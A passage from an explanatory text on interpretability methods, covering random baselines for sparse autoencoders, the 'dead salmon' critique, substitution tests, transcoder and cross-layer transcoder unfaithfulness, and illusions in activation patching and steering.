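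These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents active per token:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary compares the baselines with trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), concept detection (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline scores for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, although the body of the paper gives its interpretability as 0.88. The baseline score for detection comes from the frozen decoder. No single baseline comes that close on all three measures, because the frozen decoder is much worse at editing and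 the soft-frozen decoder is worse at detection. Across three layers in two models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

The detection test picks the one latent that best separates texts with a concept, such as a particular language or sentiment, from texts without it. Guessing would be right half the time. The test uses only the latents' values, which come from the encoder, and the encoder is still trained when the decoder is frozen. A latent in the frozen-decoder baseline could therefore learn to detect French and still have a random atom. The frozen encoder's score of 0.64 is a better guide to what random latents can do. Even that score is raised by picking the best of many latents, since the highest of 73,728 random draws from a normal distribution is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean.

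The editing test replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A perfect edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the one fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen decoder explained none of the variance and detected concepts no better than guessing, but it scored 0.485 on the editing test, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. Every dictionary for that layer, and for a later layer of Gemma, scored between 0.48 and 0.54, which is so close to the score for changing nothing that the small gaps are better explained by the test's insensitivity than by similarity between the dictionaries.

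### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder gives the most striking results, but its atoms can learn a good deal. Let s be an atom's starting direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The atom can then move to

d = 0.8s + 0.6u

The vector 0.8s + 0.6u has length 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine similarity with s is 0.8, so it satisfies the rule, and its cosine similarity with u is 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, a random start is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so nearly every atom can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with whichever feature reduces the loss most. Two random directions would almost never be that similar, since 0.6 is about 29 standard deviations from zero.

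Several atoms together can match u more closely than one atom can. If four atoms start in unrelated directions and all move towards u, their sum has a component of 2.4 along u and about 1.6 perpendicular to it, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.83 with u. This matters for the editing test because it can change many latents at once.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any atom can reach a given feature's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They take this as evidence that the baseline succeeds without meaningful directions. But the calculation concerns atoms that point exactly along the feature, and an atom with a similarity of 0.6 to the feature can still carry a lot of information about it.

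Their results with stricter limits support this reading. Raising the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers an atom's largest possible perpendicular component from 0.6 to 0.31, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. With the atoms frozen, it fell to 0.56. Most of the loss therefore came from removing the last bit of freedom to move, which suggests that a small learned component accounts for much of the gain over frozen atoms.

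The baseline still supports the narrower conclusion that a dictionary can score well even if none of its atoms points closely along a feature. Similarly, Korznikov and colleagues found that most of an ordinary autoencoder's atoms had barely turned from their random starting directions after 5% of training, yet it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end. They describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves. For new designs, they recommend training all three baselines on the same data, with several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap on each measure separately.

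### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to describe any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

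In the paper's main example, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights, averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens, and applied PCA in every layer. They then tested each component for correlation with the sentence's sentiment, and some correlations were significant at the 5% level. If there were 600 combinations of layer and component, about 30 would pass by chance. The paper acknowledges that a standard correction for multiple tests would probably leave none of these correlations significant.

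A simple classifier also predicted sentiment from the averaged activations better than chance, and a correction would not explain this. Even a random network gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different vectors, so the average depends on which words a sentence contains. The average therefore carries real information about sentiment, but that information was already in the words before the network processed them.

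The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or an uncorrected number of tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly, as when a few clusters stand in for a continuous range.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, a classifier can read a concept from the activations, and someone concludes that the network computes it.

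According to the paper, non-identifiability is the deepest problem. Suppose a network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Every output stays correct if only A or only B is set to 0. An explanation that uses only A therefore fits as well as one that uses only B, and neither is simpler. Comparing them with random networks doesn't help either, because both would beat that baseline. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does help, because the output changes, which is inconsistent with the explanation that uses only B.

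For claims that a baseline can test, the paper proposes repeating the analysis on B random networks and computing

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper tried the test on three kinds of information, with 100 random networks each time:

- Sentiment: classifiers on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers on random versions of BERT.
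- Parts of speech: only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions.
- The locations of places: the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M already predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers on top of them reduced this to about 0.38 by the end. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear in the final layers.

Keeping the embeddings in the baseline mattered in the last example, because a comparison with guessing would have made geographical information seem to come from the layers when it was mostly in the embeddings. The sentiment result doesn't rule out that BERT represents sentiment, because the test used 1,000 sentences and averaged over all the tokens, and either choice could hide a real difference.

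Testing many layers also brings back the original problem from the salmon study, that when many tests are run, some pass by chance. With 12 layers, a simple correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/12, and p can reach that threshold only with at least 239 random networks. That is feasible for small classifiers, but each of the Gemma autoencoders took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so training 239 of them on one processor would take about four months.

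### What passing and failing each show

If a random baseline does about as well as the real analysis, the score can't support a claim about whatever the baseline removed, though the summary may still be true. Trained and random models can reach the same auto-interpretability score with different kinds of latent, as the entropy measure suggests. A trained network may also use a feature that a random network only passes along. For example, a latent for "serendipity" could appear in both, and the trained network could still rely on it to predict the next word. A more specific measure, or a task where the answer requires computation, may reveal a difference that the first score missed.

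If the real analysis does clearly better than the baseline, the result depends on what the baseline removed, but the summary may still have the wrong parts. The chess dictionaries beat their baseline by a wide margin, but their coverage was about half that of linear probes, so many properties had no accurate latent of their own. A dictionary with a merged "red square" latent could also beat a random baseline easily if the network had learned to recognise colours and shapes.

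Beating a random baseline is also stronger evidence when the baseline otherwise resembles the real network. Almost any dictionary will beat one trained on fresh noise. In the Pythia experiments, models with their original starting weights differed more from the trained models than the re-randomised ones did, perhaps because training changes the size of the weights. Someone who used only the starting weights as a baseline might have mistaken a difference in scale for a difference in what the models had learned.

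Even a well-matched baseline can't show that the network uses what it has learned. If training had produced the review-length number in the restaurant-review network, a random network would lack it. The number would then pass the comparison even though it doesn't affect the output.

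## Putting the summary back into the network

To find out whether a summary keeps what later layers need, a researcher can make those layers run on it. The substitution test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on an input up to the layer that the summary describes.
2. Replace the activation with its nearest centroid, its projection onto a few directions, or its reconstruction from a dictionary.
3. Run the remaining layers on the replacement.
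4. Compare the output with the network's normal output for the same input.

A t-SNE map can't take this test, because a position on the map gives the later layers nothing to read.

If the output changes, the summary has lost or distorted something that the network uses for that input. If the output stays the same, the summary kept enough for that input. The test is good at catching missing information, but it is poor at catching features that the summary invented. A summary of the restaurant reviews could include each review's length without changing any output, because the last layer ignores length. A dictionary with one atom for each colour-shape pair also passes, because the later layers receive the same numbers whichever atoms produced them.

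Researchers usually report the result as an average. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses the standard definition of a circuit's faithfulness, which is the expected difference between its output and the full model's over a task's inputs. Suppose that substitution preserves the output for 980 of 1,000 reviews but reverses it for the 20 sarcastic ones. The agreement is 98%, although the summary has lost the information about sarcasm. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that averages can hide such failures, and cite work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which circuits generalised poorly to adversarial examples.

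Agreement also needs to be compared with a baseline. If replacing every activation with the overall mean leaves 95% of predictions unchanged, 98% is not impressive. The score also has to be measured on the same summary that people read. Shi and colleagues point out that in work by Marks and colleagues on circuits made of latents, the circuits that the researchers interpreted were small and had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

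### Matching brackets

A summary that works on familiar inputs can fail on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed this with small language models trained on sequences of brackets such as ( [ ] ) { }. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unclosed bracket. The 200,000 training sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep.

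Each model had two layers with one attention head each. An attention head computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position and a list called a key for each position it can look at. It takes most of its information from the positions whose keys have the largest dot products with the query. The first head seemed to compute how deeply each bracket was nested, and the second used that depth to find the matching bracket.

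The models were perfect on bracket arrangements that had appeared in training with other bracket types. They were nearly perfect on new arrangements, and about 75% accurate when the nesting was deeper than in training.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second head's keys and queries in two ways, using a sample of 1,000 training sequences. They either replaced each key or query with its nearest k-means centroid, or kept only the first few directions from singular value decomposition (SVD), which works like PCA without subtracting the mean. With as few as four SVD directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original in nearly 100% of cases on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original still got almost everything right, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from the original's. A gap also appeared on more deeply nested sequences,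 and simplifying with k-means produced gaps too.

The plots suggest a possible reason, since one of the main directions separated brackets at odd depths from brackets at even depths. Suppose that a simplified head can only distinguish odd depths from even ones. That is enough as long as nothing goes deeper than 2. After ( [ ] the next closing bracket has to match the round one, at depth 1, which is also the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth. After ( [ { } ] the next closing bracket still has to match the round one, but the most recent opening bracket at an odd depth is now the curly one, at depth 3, so the head picks the wrong bracket.

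The real mistakes were much like these. When the original model was wrong at shallower depths, its second head usually attended to a bracket two levels too deep or too shallow, and so did the second head of a simplified version with eight directions. The two models diverged beyond depth 10, and the simplified version did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

SVD and k-means lose the finer information because it varies less. If a key stores odd or even as ±3 and a finer measure of depth as ±0.5, the first accounts for 97% of the variance. Friedman and colleagues suggest that including deeper sequences in the sample might close some of the gaps. But any method that ranks directions by variance can drop a low-variance direction that the network uses.

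### A simplification that did better than the model

Friedman and colleagues also tested a simplification that used no data. They made the second head take all its information from the position with the highest score, whereas the original spreads its attention over several positions. This version matched the original on familiar and new arrangements and was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting.

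The simplified version improved on the original mainly at greater depths, in cases where the original already attended most to the right bracket. Suppose the head gives 40% of its attention to the correct round bracket and 30% to each of two square ones. The square brackets outweigh the round one by 60 to 40, so the original may predict a square bracket, while the simplified version predicts the round one. Someone who studied only this simplified version would expect the model to handle deep nesting better than it does. With the SVD version, they would expect it to do worse. Simplified models can therefore err in either direction, so assuming that the real network is a bit better won't correct for their errors.

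The same gap appeared in larger models that predicted the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained these models on Java, simplified one attention head at a time, and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original on characters the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. It was no lower on Java code that was nested more deeply than the training code, perhaps because the surrounding text in code written by people often indicates which bracket comes next.

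The gap was small for spaces and keywords, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. One head stood out because agreement on repeated names fell to 75% on Java, and to as low as 61% on the unfamiliar languages, when the researchers kept 16 directions of its keys and queries. This head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it, which requires more precise matching than 16 directions allow.

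These models are tiny by current standards, but the problem doesn't depend on size. The study also never simplified a whole circuit at once, and doing so might have widened the gaps. Friedman and colleagues compare the problem to early research on the retina, which used bars and grids as stimuli. Some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background, and no experiment with simple stimuli could have revealed that.

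### The right output by another route

A replacement can also give the same answer as the network on every input but compute it differently. This is a particular worry with transcoders, which replace a layer's computation as well as its activations so that researchers can trace how one latent affects the next without having to go through the layer's nonlinear steps.

Transcoders have advantages over sparse autoencoders. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) found them at least as sparse, faithful and readable in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested both on a network where each layer's output is a sum of known vectors. The transcoder's atoms had a 52.6% higher average cosine similarity with the true vectors than the autoencoder's did.

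*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how the approach can go wrong. Its example network replaces each number in a list with its absolute value, using ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random lists learned almost exactly these ReLU units. Olah then made one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a special latent for that list because one active latent is sparser than three, even though the network processes the list like any other.

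Suppose the special latent adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs and no other latent is active. On the repeated list, the transcoder correctly returns (1, 1, 1). If the first number drops to 0.9, the network returns (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) because each of its first three outputs depends on all three inputs.

Comparing Jacobians reveals this, because they describe how each output changes with each input. When Olah penalised the difference between the two Jacobians during training, the special latent disappeared, although some other latents were still slightly off. Olah presents the result as preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a network with superposition, where part of the Jacobian comes from features that happen to share neurons.

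*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that the Jacobians of six transcoders for Gemma 3 models were far from perfectly matched to those of the layers they replace. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower on this match than a sparse selection of the layer's own neurons. Nearly all of the agreement came from latents that correspond to single neurons. The other latents, which are the reason for learning a dictionary, explained only about 0.1 in most layers.

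### A missing step

An ordinary transcoder has to reproduce the network's state after every layer, which limits how far its method can stray. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, because a latent that reads one layer can write to all the later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a hand-built network with four inputs, each 1 or −1. The network decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. Its first layer computes

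e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and its second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any latents in the second layer. Eight latents in the first layer worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Comparing outputs input by input can't reveal this, because they match on every possible input.

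An intervention between the layers can distinguish the transcoder from the network. If a and c are 1 while b and d are −1, then e and g are both 1 and the network returns 1. Setting e to 0 makes the network return ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The transcoder would still return 1, because its first-layer latents have already determined the output.

The training penalty encourages such shortcuts because, once a latent is active, writing to one more layer adds little to the penalty, whereas activating a second latent adds more. A longer post on the same work reports signs of these shortcuts in real models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often used more than three times as many latents in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders for each layer used similar numbers throughout.

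The two kinds also gave conflicting accounts of how Gemma-2-2B completes the MIT software licence, where "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" leads to "sell". In the cross-layer version, the completion looked like pure memorisation. The per-layer version also contained latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These fired on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 control texts, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". This is decent evidence that the model has some general mechanism for verbs. But nobody knows its true circuit for the licence, and the post says the cross-layer account could be right.

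Readers of the post disagreed about how much a missing step matters. One cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions about new inputs. The reply was that two methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every input and still be different methods. The first view seems reasonable for predicting behaviour, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a model reasons through intermediate steps, because that depends on the method.

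High agreement with the original model is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) did not find a certain kind of circuit in its smallest model. The paper rules out poor decomposition as the reason because the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. But the hand-built network shows that a replacement can agree with the original 100% of the time and still leave out a step.

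Barez and colleagues describe the usual procedure for tracing a circuit on a single prompt, which freezes the original attention patterns and adds a correction to each layer for the transcoders' errors. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original, even if the latents are random. *DifFRACT* (2026) used a harder test, replacing 32 layers of an image generator at once, without corrections, and comparing the images for 512 prompts.

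### Two useless directions that work together

Interventions can mislead as well. The most common one is activation patching, which runs the network on one input but replaces an activation with the one from another input. To test a single direction v of length 1, researchers replace only the part of the activation along it:

patched a = a + ((a′ − a) · v) v

where a′ is the activation from the other input. If the output changes as it would for the other input, the direction seems to carry the relevant information. Distributed alignment search (DAS) automates this by training v until the patch has the desired effect.

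Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show how a direction can pass without playing any part in the normal computation. Their example is a network that copies a number x through three hidden units. With one sign changed for convenience, it computes

hidden units = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

Only the third unit transmits the input's effect to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

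The activation is (1, 0, 1) for x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) for x′ = 5. If we patch the first unit from x′ into x, the activation becomes (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. Patching the second unit changes nothing, because it is 0 for both inputs. But patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x′. This happens because the patch adds half of the first unit's difference between the inputs to the second unit, which is 0 for every real input.

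Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The model can complete a sentence that introduces two people and then has one give something to the other. If Mary and John go shopping and John hands over some milk, for example, the model names Mary as the recipient. They trained two directions to carry the order of the names, one inside the eighth layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each position separately) and one in the residual stream (the running activation that every layer adds to). They then patched between sentences that differed only in this order. The table gives the fall in the model's preference for the correct name. A fall of 100% means the model has no preference left, and a larger fall means it prefers the other name.

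| Where | Trained direction | Same direction without the part that later steps ignore | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Part of the MLP direction is provably ignored by the next step, and without that part the direction loses most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The MLP therefore doesn't seem to pass on the order of the names normally. The residual-stream direction passes both checks.

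The researchers also trained directions to change single facts in GPT-2 XL, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Patching along these directions again worked, but patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. The researchers expect such directions wherever an idle MLP lies between two working parts of a network. They recommend patching the residual stream instead, because later layers receive all their input through it.

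### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next step ignores, so a good direction may include some of that variation. They apply the check to the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the input to the output. The part of this unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that part changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, while patching the whole unit changes it to 5, so the check would wrongly reject the third unit.

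This counterexample depends on the length of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is about 0.45. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, as in the patching formula, the patched activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. The third unit then passes, but so does the combination of the first two units, because its readable part points in the same direction. This check cannot separate the two cases in a network with a single output.

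Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The MLP direction reversed the model's choice between the names in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A large percentage fall in preference can also mean very little, since a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the preference without changing the answer. In the experiment on facts, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so training may have found only a direction that produces one particular answer.

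Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the point about reversals. Several parts of the network jointly encode the order of the names, so patching one of them will rarely change the final answer. This is a fair reason to measure preference, but it doesn't justify the single-pair experiment.

The two groups agree on most of the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they too found the order of the names in the residual stream after the eighth layer, where patching gave the intended answer 70% of the time. They found hardly any trace of it in the MLP, where patching worked 4% of the time. The groups differ over what a direction like (1, 1, 0)/√2 shows. Wu and colleagues see it as a fact about the geometry of the network, which one can also describe as computing x − x + x. The direction can be used to control the output, but as an account of how the network normally copies x, it relies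 on a unit that is 0 on every input.

A later paper, *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), tries to avoid the issue by patching the residual stream and choosing parts of the activation that are nearly independent of one another, rather than those with the largest effect.

### When a part does more than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose a more general check that compares patching along every trained direction with patching the whole activation at the same place. Patching the whole activation involves no training, so its effect comes from the network. They prove that if perpendicular directions together make up the whole activation, their separate effects add up to the effect of the whole, apart from errors due to curvature.

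The copying network has no curvature, so the effects of patching each direction separately add up exactly to the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4. Patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 gives (3, −2, 1) and lowers the output by 4, and patching the third unit raises it by 4. The total is 4, the same as for the whole activation. The first two effects cancel, so the first appears only when a researcher leaves out the second. By the same rule, patching the rest of the MLP activation in GPT-2 should have an effect of roughly −55%, which added to the 46.7% from the trained direction gives −8%.

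A part can therefore easily do more than the whole. Let θ be the angle between the change in the activation and the direction in which later steps read it. If θ is the same for every input and less than 90 degrees, the largest effect that any single direction can have, relative to the whole, is approximately

½ (1 + 1 / cos θ)

This is 1.2 at 45 degrees and 3.1 at 79 degrees. For film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the formula predicted a maximum of 3.14 at the last activation before the output, and a direction trained with DAS reached 3.0. Such a direction lies between the direction in which the activation changes and the direction that the output depends on. Patching along it therefore also pushes the activation at right angles to the change that the new input causes, which also affects the output. The value of 3.0 therefore doesn't mean that the direction isolates the review's sentiment three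 times as well as the whole activation does.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested fourteen models with up to 32 billion weights. The usual version of DAS, whose training rewards a larger effect, had a larger effect than the whole patch on almost all tasks when applied just before the output. It also did so at most places inside the networks, including some where the whole patch had no significant effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the network's own effect instead. A larger effect therefore doesn't by itself show that a direction is better.

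Patching whole activations can also be misleading. In Pythia-410m, copying whole activations at two words of a review changed the output about 1.2 times as much as replacing the entire review did. The other positions still held activations from the original review, which created a mixture that no single review produces.

### A unit that only the intervention activates

Steering with a difference of means can also rely on parts of a network that real inputs never use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a small example. A network adds up three units and assigns an input to class A if the total is above zero:

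ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)
ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)
ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

Class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which score 0.25 and 0.5. Class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both score 0. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the two B activations gives scores of 0.5 and 0.25, so both now count as A. Their average score is 0.375, the same as for the real members of A.

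But the first of these activations, now (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), gets its whole score from the third unit, which returns 0 on all four real activations. The second gets its score from the first unit, which responds to a real member of A. The average doesn't show that the same steering vector worked in two different ways.

Grant and colleagues report that the switch to A disappears if they move the steered activation to the nearest point in the convex hull of class A. They take this as confirmation that the unnatural activation caused the switch. But the nearest point is the mean of the two A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network also scores 0. The hull is a poor substitute for real activations here because the network doesn't classify its middle as A.

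In real language models, they found that three common interventions all moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding a difference of means, substituting an autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching with DAS. Some of these shifts are harmless, since later layers may ignore them, but shifts can also do damage that appears only in some contexts. In an extension of the small example, the network classifies the steered input as A until another signal reaches 0.75, then switches to a third class. Normally, the signal would not cause that switch at this level.

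Training DAS with a penalty for unnatural activations reduced the shift in a language model with 7 billion weights, and a small penalty did so without lowering accuracy. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller shift doesn't rule out silent units having become active. In a ReLU network, a researcher can check for this by looking for units that are active after the intervention but zero on all the real inputs.
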